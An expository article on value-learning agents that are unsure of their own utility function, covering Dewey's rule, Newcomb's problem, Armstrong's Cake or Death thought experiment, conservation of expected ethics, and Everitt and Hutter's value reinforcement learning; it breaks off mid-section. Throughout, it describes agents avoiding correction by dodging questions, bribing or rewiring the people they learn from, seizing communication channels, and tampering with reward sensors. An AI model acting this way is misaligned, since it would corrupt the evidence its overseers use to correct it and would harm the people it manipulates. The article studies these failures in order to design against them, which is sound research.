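# Acausal control of one's own utility function

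## Agents that do not know their own utility function

An agent that is unsure what it ought to value might choose an act partly because the choice would be evidence that its values are of one sort rather than another, even though the act does not cause them to be so. This is called acausal control of one's own utility function. The subject draws on decision theory and on research into artificial agents that learn their values from evidence.

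A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* uses the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose she assigns 10 to walking dry with her hands free, 8 to carrying the umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to getting soaked, and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she should take it.

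A person can be unsure about the weather but quite sure how much she minds getting wet. A value learner, by contrast, is uncertain which utility function is the right one for it, and it updates on evidence about this. Its candidate utility functions are the ones to which it gives some probability.

### Dewey's rule

The standard rule for such an agent comes from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey 2011). Dewey objected to reinforcement learning because the agent learns to collect a reward signal, and the rewards can differ from what its designers wanted. Dewey proposed instead to provide "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted on the LessWrong reference page *value learning*) and a probability for each of them given an interaction history, which is the complete record of what the agent has observed and done since it started.

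To rate an act, the agent runs through every history that could follow it, up to some time horizon. It takes the score that each candidate utility function gives the history, weights each score by the probability of that candidate given the history, and adds them up. It then weights the total by the probability of the history and sums over all histories. In symbols:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

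Here a is the act, "past" is the history so far, h runs over the complete histories, and U runs over the candidate utility functions. The agent performs the act with the highest V.

The odd feature of the rule is the term P(U | h), which weights each candidate utility function by the probability it would have at the end of the history rather than the probability it has now. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that has to bring a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. One candidate utility function rewards a delivery to the home address, the other a delivery to the workplace, and the drone begins with equal confidence in both. It can find out where the customer is at a small loss of utility.

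The post gives no figures, so assume that a delivery is worth 1 at the right address and 0 at the wrong one, and that looking up the address subtracts 0.1. Suppose first that the drone judges every option by its present half-and-half mixture. Flying home scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and so does flying to work. Looking first scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because both addresses have equal value under the mixture, whatever the look-up shows. So the drone never looks, and it delivers half its sandwiches to the wrong address.

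Now suppose the drone uses Dewey's rule. In a history where the look-up shows the customer at home, the home function has probability 1, and flying there scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In a history where it shows the customer at work, flying to work also scores 0.9. Looking first is therefore worth 0.9, and the drone should do it whenever the penalty for the look-up is less than 0.5. The drone behaves sensibly only because it judges the look-up by the utility function it will have after seeing the result.

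Another LessWrong discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, explains this result by having the agent imagine that someone has drawn one utility function from the pool, according to the prior probabilities, and will score the agent by that function alone. The agent then has an ordinary practical reason to find out which function was drawn, even without an added desire for discovery.

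A sum of utility functions with fixed weights is itself a utility function, which has caused some confusion. A contributor to *Could you define the "Cake or Death problem" and given an example* points out that if the weights depend only on the final state of the world, the agent has a single utility function written in a complicated way. For the agent to learn, the weights must also depend on the evidence. Dewey's weights do, since the history contains the evidence. The inner sum is still one function, as *Value learners & wireheading* stresses, but it is a function of the whole history, so the same delivery can score differently depending on what the drone had seen beforehand.

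Researchers still study utility functions of this type. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, so that it can assign a utility to each possible interaction history. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, which some have interpreted as a chance of death. This difficulty does not arise for the drone.

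### What the agent may be unsure of

The probability of a candidate utility function in Dewey's formula can mean quite different things, and arguments about controlling one's own values depend on which meaning is used.

The drone is missing an ordinary fact, the customer's location. *Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to value learning, compares this with wanting to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs. The helper already has a definite aim, though it is defined indirectly. She acts on her best guess and tries to find out more, and what she learns does not change her aim.

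An agent whose values will change is in a different situation, because its later values replace its current ones rather than being a better estimate of them. Designers who cannot write down the right values at the outset may let the agent acquire them during its development, much as children do. Until then, the agent acts on some earlier set of values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) works out when such an agent has a motive to influence which values it ends up with.

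People can face the same conflict. The comments under *Value learners & wireheading* describe a hedonist who only ever cares about the next three years. He takes out a loan that falls due just after that, meaning to spend the money on pleasure. He then realizes that in two years he will care about the following three years, and will spend his days worrying about repayment. To get the most out of his plan, he has to arrange for his later self not to worry. The post describes the same problem for a machine that plans N steps ahead. The machine would prefer its successor to plan only N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2, so that they all serve the same period.

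An agent can also have its full, correct utility function and still be unable to work out which outcomes it favors. For example, a program might be designed to make paperclips if some extremely remote digit of π is even, and staples if it is odd. The program lacks the result of a calculation, not a fact it could observe. The "Cake or Death" discussion remarks in passing that whether a candidate utility function is correct may be a fixed logical matter of this kind, in which case the agent strictly needs a measure of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has) instead of ordinary probability.

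An agent can causally influence its future values, for instance by choosing its teachers, but not a digit of π or what a designer intended last year. If a choice changes the probability of either of those, it does so only by being evidence about them.

### What an act causes and what it indicates

Dewey's formula needs the probability of a history if the agent performs a given act. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about how to interpret that "if".

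Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act on whose performance expected utility is highest, counting everything the act indicates. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best expected effects, and hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives formulas for both. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the possible states of the world and Oᵢ the outcome of act A in state Sᵢ. With P for the agent's degrees of belief, the formulas are:

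Evidential expected utility of A = U(O₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Sₙ | A)

Causal expected utility of A = U(O₁) × P(S₁ // A) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Sₙ // A)

P(S | A), the ordinary conditional probability, is how likely S seems after you add A to your beliefs. P(S // A) is how likely S would be if A were to happen, with everything outside A's influence unchanged. The textbook illustrates the difference with Germany's wartime attempt to build nuclear weapons. If the attempt *had succeeded* in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we learn that it *did succeed*, we conclude that something must have stopped him, because we know he used none.

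The philosopher Fusco describes the evidential method as estimating an act's utility as if one were to learn that one had done it. Causal theorists deny that supposing an act is like learning that one has done it. This disagreement is especially important for a value learner, because it acquires its values by updating on what it learns.

The two theories usually agree. In the textbook's example, a student is 90% likely to pass an exam if she studies and 20% likely if she does not. Given the textbook's utilities for passing, failing and having fun, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. If studying causes her higher chance of passing, both theories' formulas use the same probabilities, and she should study.

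Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. You face a transparent box with £1,000 in it and a blue box whose contents you cannot see. You may take the blue box alone, or both. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her predictions are nearly always right, and nothing you do now will change what is in the blue box.

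Say you are 95% confident in her prediction and care only about money. The evidential calculation runs:

Blue box only: 0.95 × £1,000,000 + 0.05 × £0 = £950,000

Both boxes: 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000

So an evidential agent takes the blue box alone. It would do so even if the demon predicted only slightly better than chance, since the two options break even at an accuracy of 50.05%. A causal agent assigns a probability p to the million already being there, and holds p fixed whichever act it considers. Taking the blue box alone then has an expected value of p × £1,000,000, and taking both is worth £1,000 more, so a causal agent takes both whatever p is.

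People who favour taking one box argue that those who do so nearly always leave with £1 million. People who favour taking both reply that those winners were lucky in which boxes the demon gave them, and that everyone would have got £1,000 more by taking both than by taking one. They also ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants you to do well. She would advise taking both whatever she had seen, so you can follow her advice without hearing it. Philosophers have not reached a consensus.

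In a variant that the textbook credits to Brian Skyrms, the demon threatens to show you what is in the blue box before you choose, unless you pay her £100,000. An evidential agent pays, because it foresees that it would take both boxes once it knew what the blue box contained, whatever that was, and ending up taking both is evidence that the blue box is empty. On the figures above, paying and then taking one box is worth £850,000, while letting her open the blue box is worth about £51,000. The agent therefore pays to avoid learning a fact that is already settled, and that fact could equally be about which utility function is correct.

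### Acausal control and its neighbours

An agent has acausal control over something when its choice changes the probability of that thing without causing it, and the agent decides accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, a person who takes only the blue box on evidential grounds has acausal control over whether it contains the million.

An agent's choice can be evidence of something it does not cause even when no demon is involved. Suppose two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But suppose they think alike, and each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Then confessing has an evidential expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, and staying silent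 has 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4. An evidential agent stays silent because its silence is evidence that its partner will too, although the two do not communicate.

The word "control" is open to dispute. *notes on can you control the past*, a set of comments addressed to the essayist Joe Carlsmith, argues that the idea of writing on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on one's own seems magical largely because of a faulty framing. Here, "control" means only a change in probability, together with a decision rule that takes the change into account.

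The drone example also helps distinguish this way of influencing one's values from several others that are easily confused with it. Suppose the look-up no longer reduces the drone's utility, and the workplace is a long flight away, so that a correct delivery there is worth only 0.6, while one to the home is still worth 1. The drone would be better off if the home function were the right one. If it looks honestly and then delivers, its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

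Suppose the drone can jam its locator so that it always reads "home". This is causal manipulation of evidence. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the drone's evidence model, which describes how observations about its values arise and how its own acts affect them. With a crude model, the drone takes every reading of "home" as genuine, so it jams the locator, flies home, and counts the result as 1. With a correct model, the drone knows that a jammed locator would read "home" wherever the customer was. Both candidates then stay at probability one half, so flying home is worth 0.5 and the honest look-up is the better option.

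Jamming the locator is also an example of wireheading, which means gaining measured success by tampering with the measure or its evidence instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that a value learner is immune to wireheading in the traditional sense, because it updates by an abstract rule about which observations count, and physical tampering can't change that rule. The post also shows how to lose that immunity, using the example of an agent that flags handwritten nines in images and learns from people's corrections. If pressing a magic button that rewrote those people's brains would have positive expected utility for the agent, its design is faulty, however harmless the task.

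The drone could instead send the customer a message asking him to go home. If he goes, the home function is correct, and the drone gets a utility of 1 without deceiving anyone about where he is. An accurate evidence model doesn't prevent this, because the message changes the fact that the evidence is about. This too is causal influence, and the puzzle about acausal control arises when such influence is impossible.

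*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a different case, in which an agent can change its own utility function. The agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores each future by the utility function it will hold at the time, using the bug is optimal, because every step then gets the highest possible score. If it foresees how its altered self would play and scores that future by its present utility function, it leaves the bug alone, because a player satisfied with any result will lose at chess. The paper proves a general version of each result and concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current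 utility function.

This can be reconciled with the example of the drone, which had to judge by its later utility function to deliver anything properly. Under Dewey's rule, the later function is the one the history supports according to P(U | h), a standard the agent holds from the start. Overwriting the drone's memory with "home" would add an event to the history but give no evidence about where the customer is. Without such a standard, learning may merely replace the agent's first utility function with others. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent like this, if it judges by its current function, will want to turn itself into one that does not learn.

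For an acausal case, suppose an engineer decided last year which address the drone should serve and recorded the decision in a sealed file. The same engineer tuned the steering, and engineers who choose "home" tend to bias the steering towards home. The drone's turn towards home is therefore some evidence of what the file contains, but it does not change the file, the locator or the code.

A little algebra shows where such evidence would enter Dewey's rule. The history h includes the agent's own acts, so P(U | h) may depend on them. If both probabilities in the formula belong to one consistent set of beliefs, and every probability takes the past as given, the formula rearranges to:

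V(a) = Σᵤ P(U | a) × (the score to expect from U, if U is correct and the agent does a)

The evidential reading weights each candidate utility function U by P(U | a), its probability given the act a. On the causal reading, when the act has no effect on which candidate is correct, the weight is P(U) instead, which is the same for every act. An evidential agent can gain from this difference when P(U | a) varies between acts and some candidates are easier to satisfy than others. Conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that the average of one's possible later probabilities equals one's present probability, seems to rule out such a gain. Can an agent that models its evidence correctly, and cannot causally affect the facts that settle its values, still have reason to steer those facts?

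## Why a good learner should not expect to shift its values

Suppose an agent thinks its designers are equally likely to want it to bake cakes or to kill people, and killing is easier. The agent can ask a programmer which one they want, or it can bribe her to say "death". Intuitively, the bribe would be as useless as the drone's jammed locator, because a bribed answer is no evidence of what the designers want.

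If a programmer who has taken no bribe gives the right answer 90% of the time, she is nine times as likely to say "death" when death is correct as when cake is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, so the probability that death is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A programmer who has taken the bribe says "death" in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5, provided that the decision to offer the bribe is not itself evidence of which account is correct.

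An agent could also use subtler methods than bribery. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, mentions asking people questions when they are tired, wording the questions ambiguously, and taking over the communication channel so that the agent answers itself. He also mentions the trolley problem, in which people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally quite similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples could pick whichever case leads to the principle it wants.

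An agent with an accurate evidence model would discount all of these answers, as it does the bribed one. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 forum post *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* compares such an agent to an experimenter who tampers with his own experiment. The result is evidence only of his own decisions, which he already knew.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A bribe that sometimes fails doesn't change the agent's expected probability for death either, even though the answer is then partly sincere. Suppose the bribe works 80% of the time, whatever the truth is, and that otherwise the programmer answers as she would have without it. If death is correct, she says "death" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If cake is correct, she says it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent has a 90% chance of hearing "death", which would raise its probability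 for death from 0.5 to about 0.544, and a 10% chance of hearing "cake", which would lower it to 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.544 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5, the agent's starting probability.

The figures don't matter. Let H be any hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. The average of the agent's possible later probabilities for H, each weighted by how likely it is, comes to:

P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)
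= P(H and E) + P(H and not E)
= P(H)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because E either turns up or does not. The derivation also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule, so that if it sees E, its new probability for H will be its current P(H | E).

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this result in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It is a case of the law of total expectation, according to a LessWrong reference page with the same title. Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631. Accusers counted an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. Suppose an accuser starts with a probability of 0.3 that a woman is a witch, and either finding would raise it to 0.6. His expected later probability is then 0.6, but by the theorem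 it must be 0.3, so at least one of his two inferences is wrong.

Yudkowsky concludes that no plan can give you reason to expect more confidence in "a fixed proposition" than you have now. You can look for evidence to test a theory, but you can't look for evidence that will confirm it on average. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey said much the same about value learners: as long as the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved, the agent cannot deliberately act to make one of those functions more probable.

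Armstrong connects the theorem with the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, someone who knows what her probability for H will be later should have that probability now. If she is unsure what it will be, her current probability for H, conditional on her later probability being x, should be x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives conservation of expected evidence.

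The principle is plausible only for people who expect evidence to change their minds. A man who knows that a hypnotist will make him certain he can fly has no reason to be certain today. But a value learner is supposed to change its values because of evidence, so a similar principle ought to apply to it. If it knows what its values will be after it learns more, it should have those values already.

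### Cake or Death

Armstrong shows what goes wrong without such a principle, using an example that takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent in it follows a version of Dewey's rule. It chooses the act a that maximises:

Equation 1: Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σᵤ P(C(u) | w) × u(w)

Here e is the evidence the agent has so far, w runs over possible worlds instead of interaction histories, and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The correct function is the one picked out by whatever facts the designers have programmed the agent to treat as settling its values, so the term does not commit Armstrong to any objective morality.

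The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. One candidate utility function gives 1 for every cake, and the other gives 1 for every death. Each has a probability of 0.5. Before acting, the agent can ask a programmer which is correct. Asking takes no time or resources, and her answer would settle the question.

If the agent doesn't ask, it remains evenly divided. One cake is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it causes three deaths. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favors, and it considers the two answers equally likely. In what Armstrong calls the naive version of the problem, the agent judges both outcomes by the mixed values it has now:

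Asking: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1
Not asking: 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask, because if it heard "cake", it would pass up an option worth 1.5 by its present values and choose one worth 0.5. Not asking is the same mistake the drone made when it never looked up the address.

The mistake comes from replacing P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a) in equation 1. The second expression does not depend on the world, so cake keeps a probability of 0.5 even in the world where the programmer has just said "cake". Armstrong describes this version as common and says that Dewey's paper mixes the two versions.

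Equation 1 itself gives a sensible result, which Armstrong works out in his earlier forum post *Cake, or death!*. The agent's one cake is worth 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and its three deaths are worth 3 in the world where she says "death", so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". This is the sophisticated version. Asking now leads for certain to one cake, which the agent will then value at 1. If it doesn't ask, nobody has told it anything, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each, and three deaths are still worth 1.5:

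Asking: 1 × 1 = 1
Not asking: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths although it knows what the answer would have been. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

If cakes were the easy option, the agent would have the opposite motive. Suppose it could make three cakes or cause one death, and again foresaw the answer "cake". Not asking would be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and asking would be worth 3, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 in order to ask, even though it already knew the answer. Armstrong warns that it might give up things that matter a great deal to people.

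The agent applies equation 1 correctly in both cases. The problem is the evidence model, P(C(u) | w), that its designers supplied. Under this model, hearing the programmer's answer changes the probabilities of the candidate utility functions, but knowing what she would answer does not, as if her answer made cake correct instead of reporting that it was.

*Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* gives a human example. A child wants to steal a cookie and takes its morality mainly from its parents. It strongly suspects they would tell it stealing is wrong, so it takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong gives the child a utility of 0 for leaving the cookie, 1 for stealing it without having been told not to, and −1 for stealing it after being told. Given these numbers, the child is right not to ask, because if it asks, the best it can then do is leave the cookie and get 0.

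One commenter on the post replied that the child isn't morally uncertain, but knows that parents punish a child less for doing something they hadn't expressly forbidden. Another described a boss who pays his staff by their sales and avoids asking them much, but would forbid any unscrupulous method if they asked him about it. Armstrong granted that the child example was imperfect. In Cake or Death, by contrast, nobody punishes the agent, and it avoids asking only because of how its values update.

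A commenter on *Cake, or death!* found that the problem disappears if each world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might follow. Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent doesn't ask contains no answer. In the commenter's version, every world includes what the programmer would say if the agent asked, and whether cake is correct can depend on that answer. An agent that knows she would say "cake" already gives cake a probability of 1. If it doesn't ask, it bakes one cake and gets a utility of 1, the same as it would get by asking.

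### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong turns this idea into a condition on the agent's probabilities, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function u and every act a:

Equation 2: E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

E is the expected value, the average over everything the agent might observe after the act. An act may greatly change a candidate's probability, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction of the change. Asking an open question passes this test, since it moves the probability of cake to 1 or to 0 with equal chances, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The sophisticated agent fails the test because the expected probability of cake is 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, and P(C(u)) cannot equal both.

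A follow-up post from 2014, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, rewrites the condition to require the same expectation for any two acts a and b. Armstrong thought that comparing every act with the present probability gave too much weight to the default, since doing nothing is also an act. Under the new condition, the agent that foresees "cake" has to end up with the same expected values whether it asks or not, so it must value cake as soon as it knows what the answer would be.

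Equation 2 prevents the agent from moving probability toward a candidate that it knows to be easy, but it fails when the agent does not yet know which candidate is easy. Suppose the agent will have to choose either between three cakes and one death or between one cake and three deaths, and will learn which before it chooses. Without further information about its values, it will make three of whichever is easy. This has a 0.5 chance of being the right thing to make, so the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

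But suppose the agent expects a reliable source to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". Once it hears this and finds out which thing is hard, it will make one of that thing and get 1. It would therefore rather not hear the statement, and will avoid asking if it can. If the source were instead going to say "the moral value is the easy one", the agent would get 3 instead of 1.5, so it would strongly prefer to hear the statement.

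Equation 2 does not rule out either motive, because cake and death are symmetric and the agent's expected probability for each stays at 0.5 whatever it does. Hearing that the hard option is the moral one changes the agent's probabilities only when combined with knowledge of which option is hard. It lowers the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 if cake is easy, and raises it to 1 if cake is hard. These shifts cancel on average, but both reduce the agent's utility.

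*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* has an earlier version of this case. The agent gets one attempt to make one cake or one death. It always succeeds at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one with probability 0.1, but it does not know which task is easy. If it guesses, it succeeds 55% of the time and has the right goal half the time, for an expected utility of 0.275. If it then overhears that the true morality is the hard task, its expected utility can never exceed 0.1, even if it learns everything else. Armstrong says the agent would prefer to have manipulated or murdered the speaker.

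Some readers were not persuaded. One imagined an ordinary agent that thinks an act is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and then hears from a trusted person that it is worth 0.1. The bad news gives the agent no reason to wish it had killed the person who brought it. The reader is right about news that comes as a surprise. If the agent in the 2015 version doesn't know whether the source will name the hard option or the easy one, and gives each a probability of 0.5, then listening is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is better than 1.5. It wants to avoid the statement only if it knows in advance what the source will say and has not yet drawn the conclusion. Armstrong's reply drew this distinction between being told something and knowing that one would be told it. The 2015 paper explicitly assumes that the agent *expects* to hear the statement.

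To close the gap, Armstrong strengthens the condition. For every candidate u, every act a and any fact h:

Equation 3: E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be "death is easy". If the agent asks and learns that the moral value is the hard one, the probability that death is correct, given h, becomes 0. Equation 3 then requires this probability to be 0 when the agent doesn't ask. The same holds for cake when cake is easy. The agent will therefore make the hard thing and get 1 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. Equation 2 is the special case in which h is trivially true.

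An agent that follows equation 1 and satisfies equation 3 would never avoid free information about facts, values, or a mixture of the two. It would look for information about its values only to make better decisions. If it had no power to affect the world, it would not care whether its values changed. Armstrong considers adding an extra desire to learn about values, which might be useful early in an agent's development, but the agent would then have a reason to avoid anyone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because that person might make it unlearn something.

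Armstrong suspects that equation 3 may be too strong, and says that it may be necessary to restrict the facts h. He does not say which facts to exclude, but the bribed programmer provides an example. Let h be "the programmer says 'death'". The probability that death is correct, given h, is 0.9 if the agent asked her honestly and 0.5 if it bribed her. A good learner ought to discount an answer because it bribed someone to give it. Taken literally, equation 3 would forbid this, because it requires both probabilities to equal P(C(u) | h). The 2014 version of the condition avoids this problem because it covers only events that are independent of the agent's acts, such as "cake is hard", and so excludes what the programmer says.

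### A requirement on the design

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about any agent that updates by Bayes' rule, as the agents in Cake or Death do, so several readers of Armstrong's posts asked how those agents could violate it. Armstrong replies in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* that they don't. The child who steals the cookie can be a good Bayesian with permissible utilities. Its behavior is wrong only by a further standard that designers impose because of what they think learning values should be like. Someone could consistently hold that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars, or if and only if they ask about it. Armstrong objects that values should not depend on such things.

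The algebra shows where the extra standard comes in. Suppose the agent does a and then makes some observation o. The derivation of the theorem, with every probability now conditional on a, gives:

Σₒ P(o | a) × P(C(u) | o, a) = P(C(u) | a)

Probability theory guarantees that the agent cannot expect what it observes *after* the act to move its probabilities away from P(C(u) | a). Equation 2 also requires P(C(u) | a) to be the same for every act, which no theorem guarantees. The probabilities of most propositions that an agent can affect depend on how it acts. Armstrong can't change his expectation of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but if he were powerful enough to build and destroy pulsars, he could change his expectation for next year. He can also predictably change the probability of what he himself will do in the next ten seconds.

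*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper, illustrates the difference with a coin that determines which of two reward functions (treated here as utility functions) an agent should follow. The coin has been tossed, but the agent hasn't seen the result. If the agent looks, its probability for the heads function becomes 1 or 0 with equal chances. If it doesn't look, the probability stays at 0.5. The average is 0.5 either way. But if the agent can also turn the coin to heads, it can make that probability 1 whenever it likes. The post calls a learning process unriggable if it does not allow this.

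Whether turning the coin breaks the condition depends only on how the designers defined the correct utility function. If the correct function is the one that matches the coin at the end, the agent can choose which function is correct by setting the coin, which breaks the condition. If it is the one that matches how the coin originally landed, an agent that sets the coin to heads without looking has learned nothing, so its probability for each function stays at 0.5.

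Armstrong says that conservation of expected ethics would be automatically true "if morality were something real and objective", and that otherwise it is a goal for designers. A commenter replied that morality would also have to be immutable, because next year's pulsars are real and objective, yet a powerful enough agent could change their number. Another commenter worried that an agent whose morality was independent of its decisions would have to believe that it was already good or bad, whatever it did. This doesn't follow, because only the moral standard has to be independent of the agent's decisions. How well the agent meets that standard still depends on what it does.

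Even an agent that meets the condition may behave badly. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, considers an agent that learns from people's answers and thinks two utility functions equally likely. The agent could ask people a question, build a robot that rewires them at random to give one answer or the other, or build a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. All three options leave the expected probability of each function at 0.5.

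In Cake or Death, if the agent treats whatever people finally say as the truth, random rewiring is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the same as asking. The agent then has no reason to prefer leaving people alone, and a small advantage to either option could decide its choice. If the correct function instead depends on what people wanted before the robot arrived, an agent with an accurate evidence model values random rewiring at only 1.5, because an answer that the robot picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the agent evenly divided. This doesn't rule out a robot that reverses people's answers. An agent that knows about the reversal can work out what they would have said, so it loses no information, and equation 1 by itself gives it no reason to object to what happened to them.

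In a comment on the 2016 post, Ryan Carey notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described roughly the same condition in 2008 and called it Weak Desire Reflection. Carey adds that Arntzenius also described Belief Reflection, which matches conservation of expected evidence.

Building an agent that satisfies these equations is harder than stating them. For the sophisticated version of Cake or Death, a commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggests the obvious fix of working out what the agent would expect to believe if it asked, and using the same probabilities if it doesn't. With several advisers who might disagree, there is no single act of asking to copy the probabilities from. The commenter concludes that the agent then needs one probability distribution over the candidates, which it updates whenever its beliefs about what the advisers would say change. The designers would have to supply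 that distribution, and it would have to cover every way the agent might come across evidence about its values.

Armstrong admits that "it isn't clear how to design such an agent". He suggests assigning initial probabilities to the candidates and to ordinary facts, then rescaling them until the equations hold, but he doesn't know whether this works in general or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. In the rest of the paper, he drops the probabilities of correctness and turns to indifference, a design that adjusts the agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by influencing whether or how its values change.

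## Formal guarantees against manipulated learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent design that satisfies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, and proves that such an agent has nothing to gain from tampering with its evidence.

One example is an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A moderately intelligent agent would try to win, but a more intelligent one would realize that it could alter its sensors to report 1 whatever happened on the board. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that an agent maximising expected reward will rewire its reward signal whenever it can, if the rewired signal is higher than any legitimate reward.

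Everitt and Hutter keep the reward signal, but their agent treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function rather than as the goal itself. They call this value reinforcement learning.

### Predicting rewards and learning from them

The agent performs one act, which brings about a state of the world that includes the chessboard and the agent's sensors. A chess judge, who has the true utility function, looks at the state and issues a reward equal to the state's utility. Everitt and Hutter call this the inner reward. The agent sees only the observed reward, which is what its sensors report. This equals the inner reward if the sensors work, but if the agent has fixed them at 1, it observes 1 whatever reward the judge issued.

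The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B contains its ordinary predictions: B(s | a) is the probability that act a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. C contains its beliefs about the utility function. C(u) is the initial probability of candidate u, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give state s a utility of r. When the agent observes r in state s, it rules out every candidate that gives s some other utility, and scales up the rest:

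C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

B accounts for broken sensors, but C does not, because it treats every observed reward as if it were the inner reward. This is the same crude evidence model that made it worthwhile for the drone to jam its locator.

The agent rates an act by Dewey's rule, with a state and a reward in place of a history:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵣ B(r | s) × Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s)

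Everitt and Hutter show what goes wrong if the agent picks the act with the highest V. Suppose it can bring about either a neutral position or a lost game, and can set its sensors however it likes. It has two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to a loss and u₂ assigns 1. The true function is u₁, which the agent considers more likely, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

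If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensors at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost game. Only u₂ fits this observation, so u₂ will have a probability of 1, and under u₂ the loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, so the agent loses on purpose to "learn" that losing is good.

The same thing happens with any set of candidates. Every candidate that is consistent with the observed reward r gives the state a utility of r, so the last sum in the formula always equals r, and V(a) is the expected observed reward. Without further restriction, this value learner behaves exactly like the reward maximiser it was supposed to replace.

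### The consistency condition

Tampering makes the two sets of beliefs disagree. If the agent loses the game with its sensors fixed at 1, B gives an observed reward of 1 a probability of 1. C gives it a probability of only 1/3, because u₂ is the only candidate that rates a loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent choose only among consistency-preserving acts. An act preserves consistency if, for every state s to which it might lead and every reward r:

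B(r | s) = C(r | s)

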